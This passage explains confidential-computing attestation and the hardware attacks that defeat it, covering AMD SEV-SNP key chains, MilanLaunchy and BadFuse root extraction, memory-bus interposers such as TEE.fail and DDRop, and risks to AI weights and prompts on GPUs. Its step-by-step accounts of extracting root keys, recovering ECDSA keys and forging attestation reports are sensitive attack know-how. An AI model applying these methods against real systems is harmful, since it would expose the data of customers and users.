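### How AMD ties the key to the version

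SEV-SNP signs its reports with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). Each chip has a different VCEK for every combination of firmware versions. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, worked out how the chip computes this key.

Each trusted component has a security version number between 0 and 255. The chip starts from a secret root, S(255), which it gets from its fuses, and computes a chain of values:

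S(i−1) = H(S(i))

H is the hash function SHA-384. Anyone can compute it, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it, so the chain can be computed only from higher version numbers to lower ones.

Suppose the boot loader is at version 10. The boot code in read-only memory applies H to the root 245 times to get S(10), and uses S(10) to compute a secret for the version 10 key. It applies H once more to get S(9), and gives the boot loader both the secret and S(9). It then locks the root and erases the values for higher versions. Firmware at version 10 can compute S(8) = H(S(9)), then S(7), and so on down to S(0), so it can produce the keys for versions 0 to 9 as well as its own. To produce the key for version 11, it would need S(11), which it could compute only by reversing H.

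If version 10 has a serious bug, AMD fixes it and releases version 11. An attacker can still install version 10, take it over and steal everything in it, but can't sign a report as version 11. For compatibility, AMD deliberately lets an operator report an older version than the one installed, but never a newer one.

The full calculation repeats this chain for each component. Four components use it at present: the boot loader, the security processor's operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode. When one component's version v is settled, the next chain starts from

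S′(255) = H(00000000 ‖ S(v))

where the zeros stand for eight zero bytes that keep the two chains apart. The last value becomes the private signing key.

An attacker who controls an old boot loader can choose any numbers for the components after it, even 255. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, because the report still has to show the boot loader's low number. But customers must check every number separately, because even a very high microcode number proves nothing if the boot loader is out of date.

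AMD's key server certifies which public key belongs to which chip and versions. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), the server creates certificates on request, each valid for seven years.

Attestation also depends on the signature algorithms, which are ECDSA for AMD's reports and RSA for the certificates behind them. An attacker who could break either one could forge a report without access to a chip.

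### Why customers have to set a minimum

A report signed by version 10 still has a valid signature and certificate after version 11 comes out. A customer who checks only these gets no benefit from the key chain, because a host can run the broken version, report it truthfully and still receive the disk key.

The customer's software therefore has to set a minimum version for each component and raise it after each security fix. AMD publishes the numbers to use, for example in the "TCB Values for SNP Attestation" column of its May bulletin for EPYC processors (AMD, 2026). If customers raise the minimum before the provider has installed the update, their software will reject the provider's machines, but it will keep accepting vulnerable machines until they do raise it.

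Intel handles the same problem through TCB recovery. Its certificates also correspond to particular patch levels, and Intel publishes a signed list that marks each level as up to date or not. After Intel releases a patch and operators install it, Intel changes the list to mark unpatched machines as out of date. The customer's software compares each report with the list and decides whether to accept the machine. A customer may accept an outdated machine, or insist on the new patch level before Intel changes the list.

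An unpatched machine passes attestation until the list changes. In 2022, the research project SGX.Fail drew attention to how long this can last. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable SGX machines still had "trusted" status months after the flaws became public. ÆPIC Leak exposed SGX's signing keys the same year. During such a gap, an attacker can use a published flaw to break a machine that still passes attestation. The delay gives operators time to install updates but leaves customers at risk in the meantime. To avoid that risk, customers have to set a stricter minimum than Intel's and accept that some machines will fail the check.

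### The root secret leaks through a voltage drop

AMD's chain is secure only if S(255) stays secret. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues showed in 2021 that someone with physical access to a chip could bypass the chain.

When an AMD server starts, the boot code loads a public key from the flash memory and compares its hash with the hash stored in read-only memory. The researchers briefly lowered the chip's supply voltage during this comparison. If the timing was right, the processor made an error and accepted their public key in place of AMD's. They could then run any firmware they had signed.

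The equipment was a microcontroller costing about $30 and a flash programmer costing about $12. Even after careful tuning, only one or two attempts in a thousand succeeded, but the microcontroller reset the machine and tried again automatically. The average wait for a success ranged from 13.5 minutes on a Zen 1 chip to 46.5 minutes on a Zen 3 chip.

To get the signing keys, they gave their own firmware the version number 255. The boot code reads this number from the firmware's signed header, so anyone who can sign firmware can choose it. The boot code treated their firmware as the newest version possible and gave it S(254) and the secret computed from S(255). From these they could calculate the Zen 3 chip's VCEK for every combination of versions.

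AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement about the attack. Physical attacks on a running machine are outside SEV-SNP's threat model, as are later attacks that obtained signing keys by probing the memory bus. However, guards and cameras in a data centre don't help much against this attack, because the attacker can buy an EPYC processor, extract its secrets at home, and use them to forge attestation reports for a server elsewhere.

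Buhren, Jacob and colleagues suggested replacing the version number in the calculation with a hash of the firmware, as in an industry design called DICE. Malicious firmware would then receive only secrets that depend on its own contents, so it could not use them to impersonate AMD's firmware. However, every update would change the key, even one unrelated to security, and operators could no longer report an older version for compatibility.

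### MilanLaunchy: running code on old firmware

In 2026, Shen and Qin, in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, obtained the same secret using only software. Their attack targets AMD's third-generation EPYC processors, code-named Milan, which have Zen 3 cores. The first stage, MilanLaunchy, takes over the security processor using old firmware. The second, BadFuse, uses that control to recover the root.

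MilanLaunchy exploits a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021 without technical details. Early Milan firmware was encrypted, and AMD's signature covered the encrypted data but not the decrypted program. An attacker able to change the decryption key could therefore change the program without invalidating the signature.

AMD protected the decryption key with an authentication code. But the secret key for that code was the same in every Milan processor, so someone who extracted it from one chip could authenticate a false decryption key for all of them. EntrySign had a similar cause, because AMD used a shared secret where it needed a public-key signature or a proper hash.

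Decrypting a program with the wrong key produces random bytes, which would normally crash the processor. The attacker therefore tries one key after another until the first four bytes happen to form a useful instruction. That takes around 2³² (about four billion) attempts, which Shen and Qin could do in a few minutes. Controlling two instructions in a row would take about 2⁶⁴ attempts, which is too many to be practical, but one instruction is enough if it makes the processor jump to code that the attacker has already put in its memory.

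The attacker gets that code into place through the boot code's recovery procedure. The boot code copies the main boot loader into the security processor's internal memory before checking the signature. If the check fails, it loads a recovery copy without clearing the first one from memory. The attacker supplies a main boot loader that contains the attack code and will fail the check. The recovery copy is a genuine old boot loader from AMD, so it passes. It decrypts to the chosen jump instruction, which sends the processor to the leftover code.

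A host can set all this up by rewriting the flash memory, for instance through the server's remote management controller. Shen and Qin ran the attack on an EPYC 7413. The server started Linux normally, and they could then load any SEV firmware.

In its 2021 repair, AMD stopped distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the boot loader's version number. It could not stop the old boot loader from running, because the flawed boot code is in read-only memory and Milan has no mechanism for rejecting old versions.

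This was enough for attestation, and Shen and Qin agree that the repair was cryptographically effective against MilanLaunchy alone. The attacker controls the security processor but has only the secrets for the lowest version number, so any report it signs will show outdated firmware, which is how AMD designed the key chain to work.

Owners who don't use attestation are worse off. AMD's Threadripper PRO 5000 workstation processors share the flawed boot code but have no VCEK, so if a dishonest reseller planted code in the flash memory, the buyer would have no signed report to reveal it. For these chips, AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) recommends turning on whatever controls the platform has against unauthorised changes to the flash memory.

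### BadFuse: finding a secret by writing over it

The fuses that hold the root are tiny switches. Each starts as 0, and the chip can permanently change it to 1. After the boot code reads the root at start-up, it locks the fuses, so any later attempt to read the root returns only zeros until someone turns off the power. Shen and Qin confirmed that this lock works.

Writing to the fuses goes through a different circuit. Computer manufacturers use a firmware routine to set fuses that tie a processor to their own motherboards. Shen and Qin found that the same routine could write to the fuses holding the root, and that nothing blocked it in the factory configuration. They couldn't tell whether AMD had left out the protection or had built it but not switched it on.

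An attacker can turn this into a copy of the secret in two ways. One uses an undisclosed feature that makes the boot code check firmware with another public key instead of AMD's if certain fuses contain that key's hash. The attacker writes the hash of their own key to those fuses, gives malicious firmware the version number 255, signs it, and receives the same secrets as in the voltage attack.

The other method recovers the 256-bit root directly, one bit at a time:

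1. Note the chip's current attestation key.
2. Set one of the root's fuses to 1, then turn the machine off and on again, so that the boot code recomputes the key.
3. Compare the new key with the old one. If it has changed, the bit was 0. If it is the same, the bit was already 1.
4. Move on to the next bit, and continue until all 256 are known.

Setting a fuse that is already 1 does no harm, so the attacker never has to guess. If each restart took five minutes, the whole process would take about 21 hours. AMD had designed an error-correcting code and a checksum for these fuses, but they were not in use. With both switched on, a few changes would have left the chip permanently unable to start before the attacker could learn the rest of the secret.

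By the end, every bit of the root on the chip is 1, so the chip can no longer sign with its original key. But the attacker now has a copy of the original root and can use it to sign reports on any computer.

### Why a higher version number no longer helps

Suppose AMD finds another bug in Milan's boot loader and raises its version number from 10 to 11, and customers raise their minimum to 11. An attacker who has the root, S(255), can apply H to it 244 times to get S(11) and sign as version 11. The same method works for version 12 and for versions that AMD hasn't written yet. The key chain only stops attackers from deriving a newer version's secret from an older one's, and S(255) is the secret for the highest version.

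The attacker can put anything in the forged report, including the launch digest of the customer's own image, a statement that debugging is off, and the hash of the attacker's public key. AMD's server will supply a matching certificate, because the chip identified in the report is a real AMD chip. The customer then sends the disk key to the attacker.

Reports forged through the RMP are easier to deal with than reports forged with a stolen root, which no minimum version requirement can shut out. The security processor signs the RMP forgeries itself and includes its real version numbers, so customers can reject them by requiring the version that fixes the flaw.

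Each chip has its own root secret, so extracting one doesn't expose the others. But most customers have no reason to care which Milan processor they get, so a hostile provider could use the secret from one chip to forge attestation reports for all its servers. A customer could accept only chips on a fixed list, but the provider could have extracted those chips' secrets before handing over the list.

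Revoking a chip's certificate is also difficult. Standard revocation lists identify certificates by serial number, but AMD gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero, so an ordinary entry can't single out one chip. AMD's server could refuse to issue new certificates for a compromised chip, but AMD would first have to identify the chip, and copies of earlier certificates would still be valid.

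Cloud providers can also sign reports with their own key, which AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) covers. Shen and Qin consider this key no safer than the VCEK, because it reaches the chip through a channel that the VCEK secures.

The attack was demonstrated only on Milan. Zen 4 and Zen 5 servers also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which stops MilanLaunchy. It is not known whether their fuses lack the same protection, but even if they do, an attacker would first need another way to run code on the security processor.

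Intel has also had a root key extracted. Unmitigated Risk reports that a researcher named Ermolov extracted one of SGX's root keys from an Intel Gemini Lake processor in March 2026 by running his own microcode on it. No update can replace that key, because it is stored in the chip's fuses. Gemini Lake chips are low-power processors for inexpensive computers, so the result doesn't show that anyone can do the same to an Intel server.

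### AMD's reply

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026 and BadFuse on 8 April. On 29 April, AMD replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", reasoning that an attacker must use MilanLaunchy first, and that MilanLaunchy exploits a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. AMD's security brief of 12 May doesn't mention BadFuse, and describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack, mitigated in 2021 and impossible on firmware released since.

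AMD's statement about MilanLaunchy is accurate, and a server is safe from it if an honest operator keeps the firmware current. But SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from a dishonest operator, who can install the old version. AMD's white paper lists this among the threats SEV-SNP addresses, giving the example of an attacker who reinstalls old firmware on the security processor.

A rollback attack usually aims to reach a flaw in old firmware that AMD has since fixed and disclosed, so the fact that a flaw is old and known isn't a reason to disregard the attack. If it were, the versioned key would have no purpose. AMD's argument works for MilanLaunchy by itself, because the key chain confines that attack to old version numbers, but BadFuse is a separate fault that removes this restriction.

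The reply also seems inconsistent with how AMD handled another attack. Academic researchers had reported a way for an attacker with physical access to run code on the security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places that attack outside the company's threat model, but AMD still provided fixes in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. BadFuse requires no physical access, and its effects last longer.

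A better argument for AMD's position is that it can do little for the Milan chips it has already sold. It can't rewrite their boot code. New firmware might block writes to the fuses, but an attacker would keep one chip on the old firmware. Shen and Qin mainly propose changes for future processors, which are to protect the root's fuses against writing, switch on the error checks and remove the replacement-key feature. Adding a hash of the firmware to the key calculation would defeat the first BadFuse method but not the second, which recovers the root itself.

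AMD could still have warned its customers. Each VCEK certificate names the processor generation, so a customer's software can reject Milan and accept only later generations. For a customer who distrusts the provider, a report that validates against a Milan certificate no longer proves which firmware the server is running, or even that the report came from a Milan server.

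## Which weaknesses are accepted limits of the hardware?

An accepted limit is a weakness that the vendor never promised to remove. EntrySign and Fabricked were bugs, because AMD had promised a protection that its products did not provide. Customers need to know the difference because a bug usually gets a CVE number, a patch and a higher security version number, so attestation can show which machines are still vulnerable. An accepted limit gets none of these, so a fully updated server still has the weakness and passes every check.

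The two main limits of today's CVMs come from the way processors encrypt large memories. The same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted data, and the processor can't check whether the data it reads are the latest version. Intel's first SGX processors had neither weakness, but they could protect far less memory.

### What early SGX checked, and why Intel gave it up

Early SGX kept a counter for each cache line, the 64-byte unit in which a processor moves data to and from memory. Every write raised the counter, and the counter went into the encryption, so writing the same value twice gave different encrypted data. The processor also stored an authentication code, or tag, with each line. In simplified form:

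tag = MAC(key, address, counter, data)

An attacker who altered the data couldn't compute a matching tag without the key. But the data, counter and tag were all in ordinary memory, so an attacker could try restoring old copies of all three together. To prevent this, SGX arranged the counters in a tree in which each level authenticated the one below. The top level stayed inside the processor, where an attacker couldn't replace it with an old copy, so old data restored to memory no longer matched it. This gave SGX freshness even against someone with access to the memory chips.

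The tree takes up memory, and the processor has to fetch parts of it whenever it reads protected data. Each additional level multiplies the protected memory by eight, according to *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in March 2021). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel wanted to expand the protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. This 2,048-fold increase would take four more levels with the same on-chip storage. Intel instead removed the tree from its server version of SGX, leaving only a small delay for encryption.

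According to Johnson and colleagues, server SGX still protects against software attacks after this change, but it no longer guarantees integrity or prevents replay when the attacker has physical access. It keeps data confidential from such an attacker only if they see the encrypted memory once, not if they watch it change.

The tree had also caught some software attacks, including memory aliasing, where two addresses lead to the same memory location, so Intel added other defences. A spare bit in the error-correction data marks each protected line. If ordinary software reads such a line through an alias, it gets a fixed value. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software has written, the processor disables SGX. Intel had no hardware that could detect an alias between two protected addresses while the machine was running, so trusted firmware checks for these aliases at boot.

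TDX's default mode, logical integrity, has a similar marker bit. An optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds a tag to each cache line, as *TME-Box* (2024) describes. The tag exposes altered data, but *SecDDR* (2022) points out that tags alone can't prevent replay, because an attacker can restore an old tag along with the old data. Like TDX, SEV-SNP has no integrity tree, and it relies on the RMP to keep the host from writing old data back.

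### What encrypted data can reveal

AMD encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes. For a block P at a given address, the result is

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where E is AES encryption under the CVM's key and T is a value that depends on the address. T makes the same data look different at two addresses, but it stays constant for as long as the CVM runs. Suppose a program stores "yes", then "no", then "yes" in the same place, and the encrypted versions are 4D, 91 and 4D. An observer without the key can see that the first and third values are equal. Anyone who also knows what the program stored the first time now knows the third value.

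On AMD processors, the host can exploit a ciphertext side channel with software alone, because SEV-SNP lets it read the encrypted memory of a confidential VM. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026) describes a tool, SNPeek, that can interrupt the VM whenever the VM requests a page and detect when the encrypted contents of a memory location change.

An early attack, Cipherleaks, monitored the memory where the processor saves a CVM's registers each time the CVM pauses. AMD responded by combining the registers with a fresh random value before each save. It did not do this for the rest of memory. Later attacks exploited leaks there, including leaks from neural networks. All these attacks could recover only values that the CVM itself wrote repeatedly.

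Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025), in *Heracles*, found a way round that restriction. The host can ask the security processor to move a CVM's page to another physical address, which a provider might do to manage memory efficiently. The move re-encrypts the page with the new address's T. This lets the host test guesses about a secret:

1. The host records the encrypted form of a secret block at address A.
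2. It sends the CVM some data containing a guess, for example over the network, and the CVM stores the guess on another page.
3. It swaps the two pages, so that the guess is now at address A.
4. If the encrypted guess matches the recorded block, the guess was right. Otherwise the host tries another.

Guessing a random 16-byte block this way would take about 2¹²⁷ attempts on average, which is infeasible. But programs often write a block in several steps. Schlüter and colleagues forced a common copying instruction to work one byte at a time and looked at the encrypted block after each byte. If the attacker knows the block's earlier contents, each step has 256 possibilities, so 16 bytes take at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses.

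Researchers used this and related methods to recover passwords typed into two standard Linux programs, keys from a cryptographic library and login cookies from a web server. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor but no physical access.

Heracles is hard to class as either a bug or an accepted hardware limit. AMD acknowledged the vulnerability when researchers reported it in January 2025. In May 2025, AMD published a new version of the SEV-SNP interface that restricts page moves, but told the researchers that this was a feature update, not a response to their report.

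### False addresses: BadRAM and Battering RAM

Two attacks that create memory aliases show which weaknesses AMD treats as bugs and which it accepts as limits. BadRAM, disclosed in December 2024, tampers with the chip on a memory module that reports the module's size. If the module reports twice its real capacity, each real location gets a second, false address. The RMP has a separate entry for the false address and can list the host as its owner, so the host can use that address to reach a CVM's page.

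In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) broke SEV-SNP's attestation with an attack that they say costs about $10 and requires one-time access to the memory module. AMD treated BadRAM as a bug and gave it a CVE number and a medium severity score of 5.3. SEV-SNP now checks for memory aliases, as server SGX and TDX already did.

Attackers do not always need to open the machine. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists administrator access to a machine with a non-compliant memory module as another route. In August 2026, researchers at Birmingham and Durham universities used a script to rewrite the configuration chip on several consumer modules and bypass Windows 11's strongest protections. According to Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026), they estimated that product lines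 with unlocked chips make up more than half of the high-performance consumer market. They attacked Windows, not SEV-SNP or TDX, but the same kind of tampering had recently required opening the machine.

Battering RAM, an attack from autumn 2025, gets past the check for aliases using an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The board passes signals through unchanged while the machine starts, then redirects selected addresses once the attacker flips a switch. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, puts the cost at less than 50 euros. The board works with DDR4, the older of the two memory types now common in servers.

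The attack was especially damaging to SGX because all enclaves on a machine share one encryption key. Once two protected addresses map to the same memory location, an attacker's enclave can read and change another enclave's data. Intel's engineers had identified this type of alias in 2021 and relied on the boot check to detect it. SEV-SNP was also affected, but this time AMD planned no fix because the attacker needs physical access to the motherboard.

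### Recording the memory bus: WireTap and TEE.fail

WireTap and TEE.fail also use interposers, but only to record encrypted data travelling to and from memory. According to the WireTap team, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), WireTap and Battering RAM both exploit deterministic encryption, but WireTap mainly breaches confidentiality while Battering RAM mainly breaches integrity. WireTap works on DDR4. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the team built it from second-hand electronics and extracted an SGX machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

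TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier research had estimated the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The setup could record only one of at least 16 memory channels, so Chuang and colleagues modified the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel. They also emptied the processor's caches to force the data out to memory, and paused the protected program at chosen moments.

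Their target was the software that produces digital signatures. For each signature, the program picks a secret one-time number k and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, it splits k into short pieces and looks up a ready-made result for each piece in a table. The researchers built a dictionary of the encrypted table entries and matched it against the entry the program used at each step, which gave them k piece by piece. A signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, where

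s = k⁻¹(z + rd) mod n

Here z is a hash of the message, n is a public constant and d is the private key. Anyone who knows k can rearrange the equation:

d = r⁻¹(sk − z) mod n

One signature is enough. Careful programming against timing leaks doesn't help, because the encrypted value still appears on the bus.

On Intel, the team extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys, which both SGX and TDX depend on, from a machine with the status "UpToDate". With that key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. On an AMD Zen 5 server, they extracted signing keys from a program in a CVM even though the processor offers ciphertext hiding. That feature restricts only the host's software, so it doesn't stop an interposer from reading the encrypted data outside the processor.

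### DDRop: writes that disappear

DDR5 sends its commands in a different format from DDR4, which makes Battering RAM's redirection impractical. DDRop, an attack disclosed in September 2026, drops writes instead. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 worth of parts for a board that runs at full DDR5 speed, whereas the TEE.fail equipment had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice.

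The board introduces an error into a write command so that the memory module rejects the command. The board then blocks the module's error signal, so the processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

As an invented example, take a program that allows a limited number of password attempts and stores the number remaining:

| Moment | Normal memory | Memory with DDRop |
|---|---|---|
| Before a wrong guess | 4D, which decrypts to "1 attempt left" | 4D, which decrypts to "1 attempt left" |
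| The program writes "0 attempts left" | 91 replaces 4D | The module discards 91 and keeps 4D |
| The program reads the number from memory | "0 attempts left" | "1 attempt left" |

An old encrypted value put back at its original address decrypts without an error because it is genuine data for that address. CacheWarp had a similar effect, but it relied on a setting inside the processor that AMD could block with microcode.

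On TDX, the researchers used dropped writes to give an attacker's CVM access to any physical address. TDX keeps the tables that translate a CVM's addresses in encrypted memory, and only the TDX Module may change them. The attacker leaves prepared data in a page and has the module use that page as a new table for the attacker's own CVM. The module writes empty entries to the page, but the interposer drops those writes. The prepared data remain and decrypt to false entries that provide the access. This step works every time.

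In TDX's default mode, the attacker can then overwrite part of a victim CVM's control data and turn on debugging by trial and error, as in the attacks on AMD's RMP.

Cryptographic integrity prevents this attack by detecting data written under another CVM's key. It doesn't stop the attacker from forging the launch measurement of a CVM they control, because that CVM's control data use the attacker's own key. A CVM with a backdoor can therefore pass as one running a customer's genuine image. The effect on SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

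| Attack | Cost | Memory | Access needed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | About $10 | Modules with a rewritable configuration chip | Control of the host and one-time access to the module | Forged SEV-SNP attestation |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Control of the host and an interposer | Read and write access to SGX memory; SEV-SNP also affected |
| WireTap | Second-hand electronics | DDR4 | An interposer | SGX attestation key |
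| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Control of the host and an interposer | Key for forging SGX and TDX reports; signing keys from an AMD CVM |
| DDRop | $159 in parts | DDR5 | Control of the host and one short visit to install an interposer | Debug access and forged attestation on TDX; smaller effect on SEV-SNP |

### Should a TEE protect against the operator's own hands?

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results of physical attacks on their memory encryption. Intel says that against physical attackers its encryption provides limited confidentiality and no integrity or replay protection, so it won't issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the DDR5 attack doesn't change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that physical attacks are out of scope and that the company plans no mitigation.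 Each company repeated its position in response to DDRop.

The vendors' own papers support treating these weaknesses as accepted limits. AMD's 2020 white paper excluded attacks on a running memory bus, and Intel's 2021 paper listed the missing protections. Cloud customers wanted to protect whole virtual machines with hundreds of gigabytes of memory, and the old design was too slow for that.

Critics such as De Meulemeester and colleagues say that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, which owns the building, employs the technicians and orders the hardware. They say a dishonest contractor could install an interposer, someone could plant the board during delivery, or a government could compel access to install it. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that vendors designed server TEEs for data centres whose operators provide the physical security, but point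 out that many applications use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks accept any machine with a valid attestation report, including one in a stranger's home.

The vendors' position is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears a hacked hypervisor or a remote administrator, and whose provider controls access to its racks. It offers little to a customer who distrusts the provider as a company. The prices also weaken the old argument that physical attacks need a specialist laboratory.

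Good security at the provider's data centre doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an attacker can use a key extracted elsewhere to sign attestation reports for another machine. The customer also needs to know that the report came from the provider's hardware. Intel suggests that platform owners identify the certificates of the machines they control, and some services have begun to require proof of a machine's location.

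### What has been narrowed, and what needs new hardware

Software and newer processors block some of the attacks that don't require an interposer. AMD's restriction on page moves limits Heracles and needs only a firmware update, but it makes it harder for providers to resize running CVMs. Ciphertext hiding stops the host from reading encrypted memory, which should block both Heracles and the older software-based ciphertext attacks. It is available only on Zen 5 and later processors, and Schlüter and colleagues couldn't measure its effect on performance because their machines didn't support it.

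Cryptographic integrity gives some protection against aliasing on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 P-core processors. Researchers demonstrated Battering RAM on third-generation machines, which don't have this feature.

Neither feature makes encryption vary from one write to the next or proves that data are fresh. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated that microcode can't change the memory encryption engine in current processors, and they expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

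A lasting repair would need new hardware. Manufacturers could bring back counters and replay protection, with overhead low enough for servers with a terabyte of memory. According to *BadRAM*, Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned such strong cryptography. *SecDDR* proposes protecting the connection between the processor and the memory module instead. Manufacturers could also integrate the memory much more closely with the processor, leaving no exposed slot for an interposer, but this would limit the amount of memory and make it harder to adapt a server to different needs.

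## What is at risk when the workload is an AI model?

An AI service usually holds secrets belonging to two parties. The developer owns the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, and the users own their prompts. The host must not see either, but most of the computation runs outside the main processor, on a graphics processor (GPU) with its own memory, firmware and vendor.

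### From the prompt to the reply

Suppose a user sends a medical question to a language model that runs in a CVM with one GPU.

1. The user's device encrypts the question with TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. The host passes it on but can't read it.
2. The CVM decrypts the question. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into words and fragments of words, known as tokens, and replaces each with a number. This normally happens on the main processor.
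3. The GPU can't read the CVM's private memory. The CVM therefore encrypts the numbers again, under a key it shares with the GPU, and puts them in a staging buffer in ordinary memory. The GPU fetches them over PCIe, the connection between the processor and plug-in cards.
4. The GPU decrypts the numbers into a protected region of its own memory and runs the model there.
5. The reply returns by the same route. The CVM turns the numbers back into text and sends it to the user over TLS.

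The weights take the same path once, when the service starts. After attestation, the CVM receives the disk key, decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the GPU. They then stay in the GPU's memory for as long as the service runs.

| Place | State of the prompt and weights | What guards them |
|---|---|---|
| Network and the host's disks | Encrypted | TLS for the prompt, the disk key for the weights |
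| CVM | Plaintext inside the processor chip, encrypted in the memory chips | Microcode, and AMD's security processor or Intel's TDX Module |
| Staging buffer and PCIe | Encrypted | Keys shared by the GPU and NVIDIA's driver in the CVM |
| GPU | Plaintext while the model runs | NVIDIA's firmware and a hardware firewall |
| Links between GPUs | Plaintext on Hopper GPUs, encrypted on Blackwell | On Blackwell, keys held by the GPUs |

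According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the memory of NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper GPU, is not encrypted, and secure communication between GPUs has to go through the host. The paper also reports that the later B100 encrypts its memory and links, but no cloud provider then offered one in confidential mode for testing. Unencrypted GPU memory is less exposed than it sounds because it sits in the same sealed package as the GPU, with no slot for the kind of interposer used to record a server's main memory.

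### The firmware that a GPU adds to the TCB

NVIDIA introduced its confidential computing mode with Hopper. Blackwell also has it, and Red Hat (2026) counts Rubin as the third generation. Programs need no changes to use the mode, but the customer has to trust several more processors inside the GPU.

NVIDIA has published little about these processors, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out their roles from the company's patents, its open-source driver code and messages intercepted on an H100 server. The Foundation Security Processor starts early and checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU and agrees on keys with the CVM. A third processor, SEC2, decrypts data arriving from the CVM and verifies commands. Copy engines encrypt and decrypt larger transfers. NVIDIA's accounts differ on whether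 the Foundation Security Processor or SEC2 turns on confidential mode and produces the attestation report.

The CVM and the GPU derive 44 keys from one shared secret, with separate keys for different engines, directions and levels of software. Each encrypted channel has a counter that increases with every message, so the GPU rejects an old message if the host sends it again. The memory encryption in today's server processors lacks this protection against replay.

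A firewall blocks the host from accessing the GPU's protected memory and most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested it by reading the whole 16 MB range of register addresses, as a hostile host might. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations returned nonzero values. Some must stay readable so that the host can manage the GPU. NVIDIA has not documented what all of them do, and the researchers asked it to explain why each is needed.

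### Why GPU attestation depends on the CVM

Each NVIDIA GPU has a unique identity key in its fuses. When the GPU starts, it combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a signing key for attestation reports. Changing the measured firmware therefore changes the signing key, a design researchers had proposed for AMD's security processor. Each report contains 64 records with hashes of the GPU's firmware and settings.

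The program that checks this report normally runs inside the CVM. It verifies that the certificates chain back to NVIDIA, uses an NVIDIA service to confirm that none has been revoked, and compares the hashes with NVIDIA's published reference values. If all the checks pass, the CVM can mark the GPU as ready for work.

The user therefore has to trust the CVM before trusting its check of the GPU. A host that controls the CVM can change the checking program so that it accepts anything. The host can also leave the program alone and steal the keys from NVIDIA's driver, or read the prompts before the CVM encrypts them for the GPU. The attacks that enable debugging in a CVM would all give the host this access, even if the GPU had no flaws.

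Intel (2026) offers a service that checks the CVM and its NVIDIA GPUs in one procedure. This moves the verdict outside the CVM, but the CVM still handles the keys and the plaintext.

### What independent researchers could examine

Gu and colleagues found six routes by which data and commands travel between the CVM and an H100. On the route to the GPU System Processor, NVIDIA encrypts the contents of each command but leaves the headers readable. The headers include pointers to the next command, and a host might alter these pointers to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. The time a large memory transfer takes also reveals something about its size.

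Another weakness is in how GPU memory is erased after use. The driver signs the erase commands so the host can't change them, but the signal reporting that the job is finished is unprotected, and the host could tamper with it. The researchers, who reported their findings to NVIDIA, did not recover any weights or prompts. They describe several of the manipulations as possibilities, some of which other checks may prevent.

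Gu and colleagues learned least about the data path most important to an AI service. Model weights and user data pass through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, and the relevant parts of CUDA are closed source. The researchers could see which keys CUDA requested but not how it used them, so they marked the path's confidentiality and integrity as unknown. They also had no access to the firmware running inside the GPU, and their server supported confidential mode with only one GPU at a time, while large models need several.

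Blackwell has had even less outside scrutiny. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a user attests both Intel TDX and the GPU, but it measures speed and doesn't try to break the protection. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), also a performance study, describes a change in how customers can share a server's GPUs. On Hopper, one customer gets the whole group of connected GPUs, but on a Blackwell B300 server the host can divide the group among several customers, who share switches that the host manages. The isolation between customers therefore depends partly on equipment that the H100 study did not examine. A customer can check the GPU's mode and whatever the CVM can see of the switches' condition.

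### A report borrowed from another GPU

Chuang's team used a memory probe to extract keys for forging TDX reports. With a forged report, they could present a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They then ran a notebook service and the front end of a language model without any TEE protection, and both passed attestation.

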